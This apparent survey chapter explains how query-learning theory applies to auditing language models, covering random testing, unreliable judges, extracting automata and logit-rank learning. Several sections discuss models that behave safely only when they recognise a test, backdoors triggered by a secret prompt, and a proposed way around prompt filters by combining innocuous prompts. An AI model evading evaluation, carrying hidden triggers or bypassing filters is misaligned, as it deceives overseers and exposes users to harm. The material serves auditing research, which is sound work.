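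It isn't clear what a simplified copy of a language model would be. In a decision tree, fixing one fact can make whole branches unreachable, so the remaining copy is smaller and easier to read. But if an auditor fixes part of a language model's prompt, the model still processes the rest with all the same weights. The auditor would need another way to simplify the network before using these methods.

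## Proofs about sampled, mistaken and restricted answers

The efficient learners described so far need an oracle that confirms a correct hypothesis and finds a counterexample to every wrong one. No red team can do this for an AI model, because a team that finds nothing may have missed the one input on which the model fails. Learners can work with weaker oracles, but their guarantees are then weaker.

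### Random tests in place of a red team

Angluin's practical substitute for an equivalence query is a batch of random tests. The learner draws inputs from a fixed distribution, gets a judge's verdict on each and checks whether its hypothesis agrees. The first disagreement is the counterexample. If there is none, the learner takes the answer to be "yes" and stops.

The batch for the i-th hypothesis contains (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2) tests. Here e is the error rate the learner will tolerate (not the base of natural logarithms), and d is the acceptable chance of ending with a worse hypothesis than that. The formula comes from a short calculation:

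1. If a hypothesis errs on more than a fraction e of inputs, it passes one random test with probability below 1 − e, and q tests in a row with probability below (1 − e)^q.
2. This is at most exp(−eq), which equals d/2^i when q is the size of the i-th batch.
3. Over all the batches, the chance that any such hypothesis passes is at most d/2 + d/4 + d/8 and so on, which adds up to d.

The learner also eventually stops, because the original method needs only a limited number of counterexamples. So with probability at least 1 − d, its final hypothesis has an error rate of at most e. This meets the definition of PAC learning with error e and confidence 1 − d.

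If e is one in a million and d is 0.05, the tenth hypothesis needs about 9.9 million tests. An auditor learning the model has to run it that many times. A developer learning the specification also needs a verdict for each test, which would take about 83 years of full-time work if a person spent one minute on each.

The batches grow because every new hypothesis is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. With a fixed batch of 3 million tests, a release with an error rate just above one in a million has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests ten such releases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The tests also have to be fresh each time, because a model trained on the old test inputs can pass them all and still have a high error rate on new inputs.

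At an error rate just below one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 9.9 billion tests for the tenth hypothesis. Methods that estimate rare failure rates from fewer tests need assumptions that are not in Angluin's proof.

### When deployment differs from testing

The proof counts errors on the distribution that supplies the tests. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as in testing, the error rate in deployment is at most K times e, so a small difference does little harm. But K can be very large. Suppose the refund assistant mishandles every request in Welsh, and only one test input in ten million is in Welsh. The tenth batch has a 37% chance of containing no Welsh. If the shop then opens in Wales and 1% of its requests are in Welsh, the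 assistant will mishandle 10 million of every billion requests. An attacker can cause a higher error rate, because every input they send can be one the assistant mishandles.

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) tried to work out how badly this can mislead a tester. Some of the proofs are much stronger than others.

Srivastava assumes that a model contains a hidden switch that a certain context turns on, as when a self-driving car behaves differently in snow. The context makes up at most a share t of test inputs and at least a share u of deployment inputs. The model gives the same outputs as a safe model whenever the switch is off, and never does when it is on. The tester sees only outputs and tries to estimate the average harm in deployment, on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the difference in average harm between having the switch on and off.

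Srivastava proves that if a tester runs m random tests, the average error of the estimate is at least (uL/4)(1 − t)^m for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe. With probability (1 − t)^m, no test contains the hidden context, and the two models produce the same results. The tester must then give both the same estimate, although their true risks differ by at least uL. Suppose snow occurs in one test drive in 100,000 and in 10% of real drives, and the car always fails in snow. After 10,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has never seen snow, and the bound on the average error is about 2.3 percentage points. The proof appears to be sound, and its argument supports a bound twice as large, because the errors for the two models add up to at least uL whenever the tests miss the context.

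The bound for testers who choose their inputs is much less informative. Srivastava scatters the hidden context at random over all possible inputs, so no choice of test is better than any other, and gets a lower bound of (tL/4)(1 − mt). The bound depends on t, the context's share of test inputs, because random scattering makes the context just as rare in deployment. For the car, the bound is about two in a million. It doesn't show that chosen tests must miss a common danger, since a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow.

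The theorem also requires, without stating it, that deployment inputs be spread so thinly that the tests cover almost none of them. If customers only ever sent one request, testing it once would reveal the risk exactly. Srivastava does describe a context that is common in deployment and infeasible for testers to find, but the example relies on cryptography and on a deployment environment that puts the trigger in every input.

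The last claim is that access to the model's internals overcomes these limits. A tester uses a probe (here, a detector that reads the model's internal state, not a membership query) to tell whether the switch is on, and corrects for the detector's known error rates. An algebra mistake in the proof of this correction drops a factor equal to the share of deployment inputs with the switch on. Suppose the detector is right 90% of the time whether the switch is on or off, the switch is on for 10% of inputs, and the model causes harm on exactly those inputs. The true risk is 10%, but Srivastava's formulas give about 1.2%, however many samples the tester collects.

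A corrected formula might work, but the comparison with black-box testing would still be unfair, because the tester with the detector also receives samples of deployment inputs and the black-box testers do not. Anyone with such samples could have judges rate the model's outputs on them and average the ratings. About 18,400 rated samples are enough to estimate the true average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For the detector in the example, the preprint's formula requires about 1.5 million.

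Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds are for worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces hidden switches.

### Models that can recognise a test

Such a switch could turn on, for example, when the model is not being tested. The model itself answers the auditor's membership queries, so a model that behaves differently when it detects a test is an unreliable oracle. Its answers correctly show what it does under test, but the auditor wants to know what it does in use.

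We can describe this by adding one more fact to every input, whether it is part of a test. If the model always detects tests, the auditor can only probe inputs for which this fact is true. A model that is always safe and a model that is safe only under test then give identical answers to every probe. In Srivastava's passive bound, t is then zero, so the tester's error is at least uL/4 no matter how many tests are run.

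The auditor has a chance if the model sometimes fails to detect a test. If it mistakes 1% of tests for real use, independently each time, about 300 tests are enough for a 95% chance that at least one of them shows its normal behaviour. But the auditor could easily misread three harmful outputs in 300 tests as a failure rate of 1%, when the model may produce such outputs nearly every time in real use. Repeating one test may not help, because the model could recognise it from the same cues each time. Reports from real users do not have this problem, and neither do tests that copy real requests closely enough.

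Experiments are needed to show how well current models can recognise tests. Srivastava writes that models can tell evaluation from deployment, but cites only two papers, from 2022 and 2023, and one of them is about sycophancy. Both are too old to show what models can do in 2026.

### Judges who are wrong or unsure

For a developer learning the specification, the unreliable answers come from judges. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that people in Baum and Lang's handwriting experiment gave very inconsistent answers about blurred images halfway between a 5 and a 7. Psychologists had already found that people are often inconsistent about where a concept ends.

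If a judge makes independent random mistakes, the developer can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is wrong about 0.4% of the time. Repeating the question does not help if the same input always gets the same wrong answer. An automated judge may repeat its mistake every time, and a whole panel may have misread the policy in the same way. Adding judges helps only if their mistakes are at least partly independent.

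Even a small rate of mistakes by a judge can produce far more false alarms than real failures in the random tests described above. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 1% of acceptable outputs and the model's error rate is one in a million. A batch of 9.9 million tests would then produce about 99,000 false alarms and about ten real failures. The learner would treat the first false alarm as a counterexample, so even a perfect model would almost never pass. The developer can have other judges check each alarm, provided their mistakes are independent.

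If judges miss 20% of failures at random, running 25% more tests restores the guarantee, but no number of tests will reveal a type of failure that they always miss.

PAC learning can tolerate a lot of random noise. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that a polynomial number of labelled examples contains enough information if each label is wrong with probability below one half, although the number grows as the noise approaches that level. Malicious errors are much more damaging. Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, cite a proof by Kearns and Li that the tolerable rate of malicious errors is at most proportional to the learner's target error rate. If that target is one in a million, an attacker who controls much more than one example in a million can defeat any learner. Developers therefore have reason to be careful about training on feedback that anyone can submit.

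#### Judges who answer "I don't know"

Angluin and Slonim studied a judge who answers "I don't know" about some randomly chosen inputs, however often the learner asks, and answers correctly about the rest. The target is again a monotone DNF formula. While reducing a reported request to a single reason, the learner can now get stuck at a request for which every further removal gets the answer "permitted" or "I don't know".

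Their solution is for the learner to also try removing two or more facts at once. If no genuine reason is within two removals of the current request, at least six other forbidden requests are, and the learner gets stuck at that request only if the judge can't answer about any of them. When the judge can't answer about half of all inputs, the chance of getting stuck there is at most 1 in 32. Trying up to three removals at once reduces it to less than 1 in 8,000.

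Once the learner can go no further, it adds every nearby possibility to its list as a candidate reason. Some of these are wrong and make the assistant refuse too much, so the learner deletes them when someone reports a needless refusal. This method therefore needs a red team that reports needless refusals as well as harmful compliance, whereas reports of harmful compliance were enough when judges could answer every probe.

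If the judge can answer at least half the time, the expected number of queries is on the order of mn² for m reasons and n facts. For ten reasons and thirty facts, that is about 9,000 queries, ignoring constants, compared with 300 for a judge who always answers. Bshouty and Eiron (2002), in *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries*, gave an algorithm that stays efficient when the judge answers only a small fraction of the probes, as long as that fraction is at least one over some polynomial.

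The unanswered inputs may not be random, because judges probably struggle most with the cases that matter most. Angluin and colleagues let an adversary choose which inputs go unanswered. A learner that receives "I don't know" ℓ times needs at most n(m + ℓ) probes. It needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries if either answer is acceptable on the inputs the judge could not decide, and at most m + ℓ + 1 if the final rule has to be right on those too. With thirty facts (n), ten reasons (m) and fifty unanswered probes (ℓ), the limits are 1,800 probes and either 11 or 61 equivalence queries.

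#### Judges who give wrong answers

Angluin and colleagues also let the adversary choose inputs that the judge always answers incorrectly. Failure reports remain correct, so the learner uses them when they conflict with the judge's answers.

In the refund example, the red team reports 1110, a request for a high amount, with no receipt, from a new account. The learner removes "no receipt" and asks about 1010. The shop permits this request, but suppose the judge mistakenly says "forbidden". The learner then settles on the wrong reason, "high amount and new account". When a customer with a receipt complains about a refusal, the learner deletes that reason and records that the shop permits 1010, so it never has to ask the judge about that request again. Somebody has to report 1110 again before the learner finds the correct reason, "high amount and no receipt".

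Every complaint about a needless refusal corrects at least one of the judge's mistakes in this way, so the total work is polynomial in the number of mistakes and the size of the rule. Angluin and colleagues extend the result to finite automata and decision trees. If the red team in the refund example never reported needless refusals, the judge's mistake would stay in the assistant permanently.

*Learning with unreliable boundary queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1995) presents a model in which answers may be wrong near the boundary of the concept, but typical examples do not come from that region. The model fits judges who disagree about borderline cases. The paper gives learning methods for several types of monotone DNF formula and for rules that require two weighted sums to pass their thresholds. The assumption about typical examples is less safe for red teaming than for ordinary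 use, because an attacker may look for inputs near the boundary.

### Probes near real inputs

Judges would have less trouble if the learner could ask only about slight variations of real inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues studied how much this restriction limits the learner when an attacker can also vary inputs. The attacker takes a random input and changes up to ρ facts. The learner has to find a hypothesis that, for most random inputs, agrees with the target on every input the attacker can produce from them.

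They proved that local membership queries do not solve this problem even for conjunctions, rules that forbid a request only if every fact on a single list is true. When all inputs are equally likely, the total number of examples and probes must still grow exponentially with ρ.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 facts and the shop forbids only requests in which 20 particular facts are all true. About one random request in a million is forbidden, so a learner that sees a few thousand examples will probably see only permitted ones. If it takes a typical example and makes ten more facts true, about 510 of the 1,000 are true, and the chance that these include all 20 is less than one in 700,000. Nearly every local probe therefore returns "permitted", and the learner finds out almost nothing about which facts matter.

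A hypothesis that forbids nothing has an error rate just below one in a million here, so it meets the PAC standard used above. But about 59% of random requests already have at least ten of the 20 facts, and an attacker who knows the list can turn any of those into a forbidden request with at most ten changes.

The restriction on probes causes the difficulty. A learner that could probe any input would start with all 1,000 facts true, then remove them one at a time. It would identify the rule exactly with 1,001 probes, but most of those probes would use requests that no customer would send.

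Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proved that a learner with only random examples and no assumptions about their distribution cannot learn any non-trivial class robustly, even against an attacker who changes a single fact. The distribution may contain only inputs on which two possible rules agree, even though the rules disagree on inputs one change away. For example, if every request in the shop's data comes with a receipt, the data cannot show what should happen without one. When similar inputs have similar probabilities, random examples are enough to efficiently learn conjunctions without negated facts, as long as the attacker can change only on the order of log n facts (about ten for 1,000 facts, ignoring constants). Local probes do not raise this limit.

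Local equivalence queries, which check a hypothesis everywhere within a set distance of a real input, help much more. In the example above, the oracle would respond to "forbid nothing" with a forbidden request, in which all 20 facts on the list must be true. The learner can then propose to forbid only requests that share all of that request's true facts. Each further counterexample is a forbidden request that lacks some of those facts, so it shows that at least one of them is unnecessary. The learner needs at most 1,001 counterexamples.

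Gourdeau and colleagues give methods that work for any distribution when the oracle searches as far as the attacker can reach. The number of training inputs these methods need grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class, and mistake bounds such as Littlestone's cap the number of counterexamples.

As with ordinary equivalence queries, these counts leave out the oracle's search, and there are more than 10^23 ways to change ten facts out of 1,000. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a simulated attacker could stand in for the oracle, though imperfectly. A red team that rewrites real customer requests does much the same job. It is also unclear how to measure distance in free text, because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning, while an attacker can add several paragraphs without changing that meaning.

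The guarantee is lost if the oracle searches a smaller distance than the attacker can reach. For many classes, no learner can then learn robustly without assumptions about the distribution, however many examples and queries it uses. A red team that checks every variation of up to nine changes therefore provides no general guarantee against an attacker who makes ten.

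## Experiments that query trained models to recover what they compute

Running a trained network on an input answers a membership query, but the network can't answer equivalence queries, so using a learner such as L* on a real network requires a substitute for them. Researchers have built such substitutes for small networks, using classes of rules that people can read. More recent work on language models starts from a regularity found by measuring the models.

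### Automata from recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to two common types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. These networks had learned to accept or reject strings, so a membership query meant running the network on a string.

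To answer equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues divided the network's possible internal state vectors into regions and treated each region as one state of a second, cruder automaton. They started with a single region containing every vector. They then explored this automaton and L*'s hypothesis side by side, looking for conflicts.

Suppose a network has learned the office agent's rule, which forbids sending a message (s) after an unapproved read (r). The crude automaton puts the empty log and the log r in the same region, but L*'s hypothesis puts them in different states, because a send is permitted after the empty log and forbidden after r. The procedure runs the network on s and rs. If the network's output differs from the hypothesis's on either log, that log is a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the network also distinguishes the empty log from r, so the region was too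 coarse and the procedure splits it in two.

Some earlier methods fixed the regions in advance, for instance by cutting the range of every number in the state vector into equal intervals. With two intervals for each number, a vector of 8 numbers gives 256 regions, and a vector of 100 numbers gives more than 10^30. Weiss and colleagues avoided this growth by adding regions one at a time, only when a conflict required it.

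Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but finding no more conflicts doesn't prove that the hypothesis is right. For some networks, the search could take a long time and produce automata with more than 30,000 states. Weiss and colleagues therefore limited time or size and kept the last hypothesis, which they report still matched the network well. They always gave L* the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it more accurate on other strings.

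Some networks had classified every training and test string correctly without learning the intended language. The extraction produced new strings that these networks misclassified. An auditor could find such errors because the intended language was simple and known, and so could be compared with the extracted automaton.

The method doesn't carry over directly to current language models. A transformer keeps information about every earlier token, so it has no fixed-size state vector to divide into regions. L* also has to try every possible symbol after each state, which is easy with the office agent's three actions but not with the 100,000 tokens a language model may have.

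### If-then rules from BERT

In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) applied query learning to transformers by asking about a small set of facts instead of free text. They studied models based on BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and looked for if-then rules connecting a person's gender, occupation, location and period of history. They turned each combination of facts into a sentence and converted the model's response to a yes or no. For equivalence queries, they used batches of random examples, much like Angluin's random tests.

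A network is unlikely to follow a set of Horn clauses exactly. If two cases satisfy a set of Horn clauses, the case with only the facts they share must satisfy it too. Suppose a payments agent accepts a large payment if it has an approver or a deposit, and refuses it otherwise. A large payment with only an approver and a large payment with only a deposit are both accepted, but the only fact they share is that the payment is large, and the agent refuses a large payment with neither. No set of Horn clauses describes this behaviour, and the original learning algorithm may never stop.

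Blum and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it looks for the Horn envelope, the strongest Horn sentence that the network's behaviour satisfies. The new version always stops. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but polynomial time if the envelope closely approximates the network's behaviour. They also proved that finding envelopes in polynomial time is, in general, as hard as learning unrestricted lists of checks.

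An envelope can leave out the requirement an auditor cares about. The payments agent's envelope contains no rules, because any Horn sentence that permits the two acceptable payments must also permit the large payment with neither an approver nor a deposit. An auditor who read only the envelope would not learn that the agent has a requirement for large payments.

The rules extracted from the BERT models showed gender biases about occupations, as earlier studies of these models had found. However, Blum and colleagues cite evidence that changing the tense of a test sentence can change the apparent connection between gender and occupation. A rule extracted with one sentence pattern may therefore not hold for another, so an auditor would need to repeat the extraction with different wordings.

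### Logit rank

Low logit rank is a property of the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. Each score, called a mean-centred logit, is the logarithm of the token's probability minus the average of these logarithms over all tokens.

The logit matrix is a table of these scores. Each row is a prompt, and each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the score the model gives that token when its input is the prompt followed by the continuation.

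For example, suppose a refund assistant outputs either "pay" or "refuse". The table shows its scores for "pay". The scores for "refuse" are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| Prompt | Nothing added | "A manager approves" | "The address has changed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High amount, no receipt | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| High amount, receipt | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High amount, damaged receipt | 0 | 2 | −2 |
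| Low amount, receipt | 3 | 4 | 2 |

With two tokens, a score of 2 means a 98% probability of paying, and a score of 0 means 50%.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Here the rank is 2. The third row is the average of the first two, and the fourth is the second row minus half of the first.

An auditor who knows the first two rows can therefore predict part of the fourth. Suppose the auditor tests the low-amount prompt twice, first with nothing added and then with a manager's approval, and gets scores of 3 and 4. The only weights that give both scores are −½ for the first row and 1 for the second. From these weights, the auditor can predict a score of 2 if the address has changed, without running that test.

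A model has logit rank d if every such table has rank at most d, however many prompts and continuations it contains. Every row is then a weighted sum of the rows for d basis prompts. For a new prompt, the auditor can find the weights with at most d well-chosen tests and use them to predict what the model will do after every continuation.

In L*, every different row needs its own state. Here, the basis needs a new prompt only if that prompt's row is not a weighted sum of the rows already there. A model can therefore have a huge number of different rows and still have a low rank.

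*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* proves that a model has logit rank d exactly when a simple machine that stores d numbers can reproduce it. After each token, the machine multiplies these numbers by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. It then computes the next token's scores as weighted sums of the stored numbers.

The logarithms are essential because in a table of plain probabilities, the rows for different prompts have almost nothing in common. A text that is likely after one prompt is usually extremely unlikely after another. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) explain in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that language models are therefore not close to low rank in their probabilities. Earlier query learners for simpler text models had assumed low rank in the probabilities.

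### Evidence that trained models have this structure

The same three researchers measured the tables of five trained models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Four are transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b), and the fifth, Mamba-1.4b, is not. The text came from Wikipedia and, in some tests, from scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages. The largest tables had about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and included only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

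No fixed low rank fits these tables exactly, so the researchers measured how well low-rank tables approximate them. They calculated each table's singular values, which show how much each extra dimension contributes. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), where α depends on the model.

When α is above one half, a fixed rank is enough to reach a given relative accuracy however large the table is, but below one half the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table's size. OLMo-7b had an α of about 0.536. OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374 before any training, so training appears to create the low-rank structure.

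However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold of one half. If the same pattern continued in an unlimited table, the root-mean-square error would fall as the rank raised to the power −0.036, so halving the error would take about 230 million times the rank. The researchers expect the pattern to continue because α stayed nearly the same in smaller parts of each table. But they observed that α tends to fall slightly as tables grow, and a further small fall could take it below the threshold.

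They also tested whether the structure is useful for generating text. They expressed a Wikipedia prompt as a weighted sum of 40,000 other prompts, then generated a continuation by running OLMo-1b only on those other prompts and combining the scores. Across 50 target prompts, the results were closer to OLMo-1b's predictions for the target prompt than were the outputs of an earlier training checkpoint or of OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens.

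This still worked, though less accurately, when the researchers shuffled the tokens of the 40,000 prompts into nonsense. One continuation of a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma described the station's owner.

The researchers suggest that an attacker might use this method to get around a filter that blocks harmful prompts, because none of the prompts used for generation needs to look harmful. The attacker would have to run the model 600,000 times to generate a continuation of 15 tokens, and would also need access to the model's scores and a way to find the weights. In the experiment, the researchers found the weights by querying the model with the target prompt itself, which a filter would block. They also found that the relationships between prompts are similar in different trained models, so an attacker might be able to get the weights from an unfiltered model, but they left this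 for future work.

### Why the learner has to choose its inputs

A low-rank model can still be hard to learn from samples of its text. Golowich and colleagues give the example of noisy parity, which has rank 2. Suppose each text is 1,000 random binary digits followed by a final digit. The final digit is 1 if a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, except that it is flipped 10% of the time.

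After the model has read part of a text, all that matters is whether the secret positions so far contain an odd or even number of ones. Prompts of the same length therefore have at most two different rows, so their table has rank at most 2. Yet most researchers believe that no efficient method can find the secret positions from noisy samples. Without the noise, solving a system of equations would reveal them.

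A learner that can choose its inputs can find the secret set with 1,001 queries. It submits 1,000 zeros and reads the model's score for a final 1, then changes each zero to a one in turn. The score changes sign exactly when the changed position is in the secret set.

The queries here are more informative than ordinary membership queries because the learner can submit any text and receive the probability of every possible next token, which could be 100,000 numbers. If a model's interface returned only generated text, the learner would have to estimate these probabilities by running the model repeatedly, and very rare tokens might never appear.

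### How the query algorithm works

Golowich and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning a model of low logit rank from these queries. It treats each prompt length separately and keeps a short list of test continuations for each.

1. The learner samples many prompts from the model and scores them on the test continuations. It picks basis prompts whose weighted sums reproduce the scores of all the sampled prompts, with every weight between −2 and 2.
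2. It samples new texts from the model and looks for weights that describe each text at every length.
3. It checks whether these weights still work for continuations that are not on its lists. If a check fails, it adds that continuation to the relevant list and returns to step 1.
4. If all the checks pass, it stops. The basis prompts, test continuations and stored scores are now enough to generate text without querying the original model.

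The check in step 3 works because the learner can calculate the same scores in two ways. After reading ten tokens of a text, for example, it can use the basis prompts of length 9 and treat the tenth token as the start of the continuation, or use the basis prompts of length 10. If the two calculations give different scores for some continuation, the current lists are incomplete.

A failed check plays the same role as a counterexample in L*. It reveals a direction in the d-dimensional space that the test continuations did not cover well. Golowich and colleagues prove that checks can fail only about d times for each prompt length, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the algorithm eventually stops.

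The learner cannot choose all the test continuations at random in advance. Suppose a model gives two tokens scores of 40 and 0 after one prompt, and 40 and 20 after another. In both cases, a million samples would almost certainly contain only the first token. But a weighted sum may shrink the scores. If we divide them all by 40, the second token has a probability of 27% in the first case and 38% in the second. The learner therefore needs scores that samples almost never reveal, and it finds the important ones as checks fail.

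Errors can also grow as the text gets longer. To limit this, the algorithm solves for the weights at all lengths together and keeps every weight between −2 and 2. If it calculated the weights at each length from those at the previous length, the largest weight could grow with every token by a factor of about the number of basis prompts. With 100 basis prompts and 20 tokens, it could reach 10^40, which would make tiny errors in the scores enormous. Finding the bounded weights is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The choice of basis prompts in step 1 makes it very likely that a solution exists.

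### What the theorem guarantees

The learned model has a small total variation distance from the original, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of texts. If this distance is 0.01 and the original produces a threat in 3% of its texts, the learned model produces one in 2% to 4% of its texts.

For texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens, rank d and a distance of ε, the learner needs at most on the order of T^13 · d^4 · V/ε^4 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial but very large: with 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, rank 500 and a distance of 0.1, it is about 5 × 10^36. Because it is an upper limit, a practical version might need far fewer queries.

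Real models have only approximately low rank, so Golowich and colleagues extended the theorem to models that are close to low rank on average. The average is over prompts and continuations that the model itself tends to produce, with a random token at the end of each. This is enough because the algorithm builds its queries by joining pieces of two texts sampled from the model, and may change the last token of each piece. It never relies on other kinds of text, where the low-rank approximation could be very poor.

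### The gap between the theorem and the measurements

Golowich and colleagues tested this average version on OLMo2-1b. They generated 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations from the model, each 1 to 20 tokens long, and measured the average error of approximations with ranks from 5 to 500. The error was almost the same when they used smaller parts of the table, which suggests it would also stay low in a much larger table.

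However, the error fell only as d^(−0.1). At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by about 37%. Halving the error requires 2^10 = 1,024 times the rank, so starting from rank 500 would require a rank of 512,000. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, since a table with 4,000 prompts cannot have a rank above 4,000.

Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs the error to fall much faster, to at most 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. A simpler version of the theorem, in which every answer the learner receives must be close to a low-rank table, gives an idea of how large C is. The largest error that version allows shrinks in proportion to 1/d^1.5 for texts of a given length, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The version for average errors is stricter, because a few errors can be large even when the average is small.

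| Rank multiplied by | Measured error multiplied by | Tolerated error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.00003 |

So if a model's error exceeds what the theorem allows at one rank, raising the rank only widens the gap. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm can learn OLMo2-1b, though a better proof might tolerate larger errors. Golowich and colleagues describe their result as the first complete learning guarantee for a class that plausibly captures modern language models. The measurements support the idea that low-rank tables approximate these models, but not that they do so as accurately as the guarantee requires.

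The algorithm may also work better in practice than the theorem suggests. The researchers ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, and learned a model of rank 4,000. One of its stories began "Once upon a time, there was a baby bear. He was very upset", and the bear then "soundly looked down the newspaper". The learned model had picked up grammar and the style of the stories, but a readable sample doesn't show how closely its probabilities match those of TinyStories-8M.

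A model of rank 4,000 is also too large for an auditor to read. Written as the simple machine described above, it needs a separate matrix with 16 million entries for each token in the vocabulary, whereas all of TinyStories-8M has about 8 million parameters. An auditor who already has a model's weights would gain little from such a copy, but one who can only send queries could study it without further access to the model.

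### Rare prompts

Even if the theorem did apply, an average over text that the model tends to produce could miss errors on the prompts that matter most for safety. Suppose one in a billion of the prompts in the average is a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). If the approximation's scores for the jailbreak are off by 20 points, enough to turn a near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance, the average error rises by only 0.00000002.

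The guarantee about the learned model has the same weakness. If the original model produces a prompt with probability p, a total variation distance of ε ensures only that the two models' probabilities for any set of continuations of that prompt differ by at most 2ε/p. For any particular long prompt, p is very small. If a prompt has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one tenth, p is 10^(−20), and the guarantee is useless to the auditor for that prompt at any realistic value of ε. The guarantee covers ordinary prompts as a group, so the learned model could still be wrong about a single prompt that an attacker has chosen.

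A model with exactly low rank can also have a backdoor. Suppose somebody changes a model of rank d so that one secret prompt makes it produce a fixed harmful message. Among prompts shorter than the secret one, the change affects at most one row. Among longer prompts, it affects many rows, but prompts of the same length that start with the secret one share one new row. The rank is therefore at most d + 1. An auditor who measured the rank would see almost no difference and would still have to try the possible prompts one at a time, as in the single-trigger class.

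The auditor can do much better if they already have a suspicious prompt. The texts that begin with this prompt form a smaller language model, whose table contains only rows from the original table. If the original has rank d, the smaller model has rank at most d, so the auditor could run the algorithm on it and get a guarantee about the model's behavior after the prompt. For a real model, the auditor would first have to measure whether the low-rank approximation is accurate after that prompt. A red team could supply suspicious prompts, but the algorithm doesn't help find them.

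*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* found that the relationships between prompts stayed largely the same when the continuations were replaced with shuffled tokens. This is some evidence that the approximation doesn't depend entirely on the text making sense. But the test used randomly shuffled Wikipedia text, so the result may not extend to nonsense that an attacker has chosen because it changes the model's behaviour.

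### Which models the measurements cover

The largest model in these experiments has about 7 billion parameters, and the prompts came from general text or from the models themselves. The experiments found low-rank structure in several small models with different designs, but they don't show how the rank changes in much larger models or how well the approximation works for requests that a model has learned to refuse.

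Safety training could strengthen or weaken the structure. If a model learned to give similar refusals to many different requests, those prompts would have similar rows, which would be easy to approximate. But if the boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers were complicated, small changes in wording could produce very different rows. In OLMo-1b, the approximation error did change with further training, dropping sharply early on and then slowly rising again.

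Researchers could test this by measuring a model before and after safety training with the same prompts, including known jailbreaks and requests it should refuse. They would need to report the error for each type of prompt separately, because the average over all prompts could stay low even if the approximation failed on every jailbreak.

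## Experiments on learning from counterexamples and on blind audits

A low logit rank would make a model easier to learn in theory, but it doesn't measure how well anyone learns in practice. To test that, the experimenters must know the right answer and the learner must not. Some researchers have hidden a rule from a language model and let it try to learn the rule from its mistakes. Others have trained a flaw into a model and asked auditors to find it.

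### Language models that learn from counterexamples

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, (ab|ac)* describes every string made by repeating ab and ac in any order. Regular expressions describe the same sets as finite automata, the class that L* learns. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify hidden regular expressions using a perfect equivalence oracle.

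The oracle is a program that has access to the target. It converts the target and the model's proposal into automata, then builds a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree. If the third automaton accepts no strings, the proposal is right. Otherwise, the program takes counterexamples from different paths through it, so that they show different mistakes.

The model starts with at most eight labelled strings and proposes an expression. If it is wrong, the program adds up to 250 counterexamples to the prompt, and the model tries again. A run ends when the model finds the target or has used 12 rounds. Liu and colleagues added three aids:

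- **Clustered counterexamples.** If every digit in some position leads to the same mistake, the program writes S[0-9]#run instead of listing ten separate strings.
- **Reflection.** The model sees its previous expression and reasoning next to the new counterexamples, and has to explain what went wrong before revising.
- **Repair.** The program checks that the new expression is valid and labels all the counterexamples so far correctly. If not, it returns the errors, and the model gets up to three tries.

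The targets had automata with three to nine states. Liu and colleagues graded them by star depth, which is how deeply repetitions are nested. The expression (ab)* has depth 1, and ((ab)*c)* has depth 2. The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also had the model try to learn from up to 3,000 random labelled strings without counterexamples.

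| Alphabet of the target | Star depth | Random strings only | Clustered counterexamples | With reflection and repair too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| a, b and c | 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| a, b and c | 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Letters, digits and # | 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
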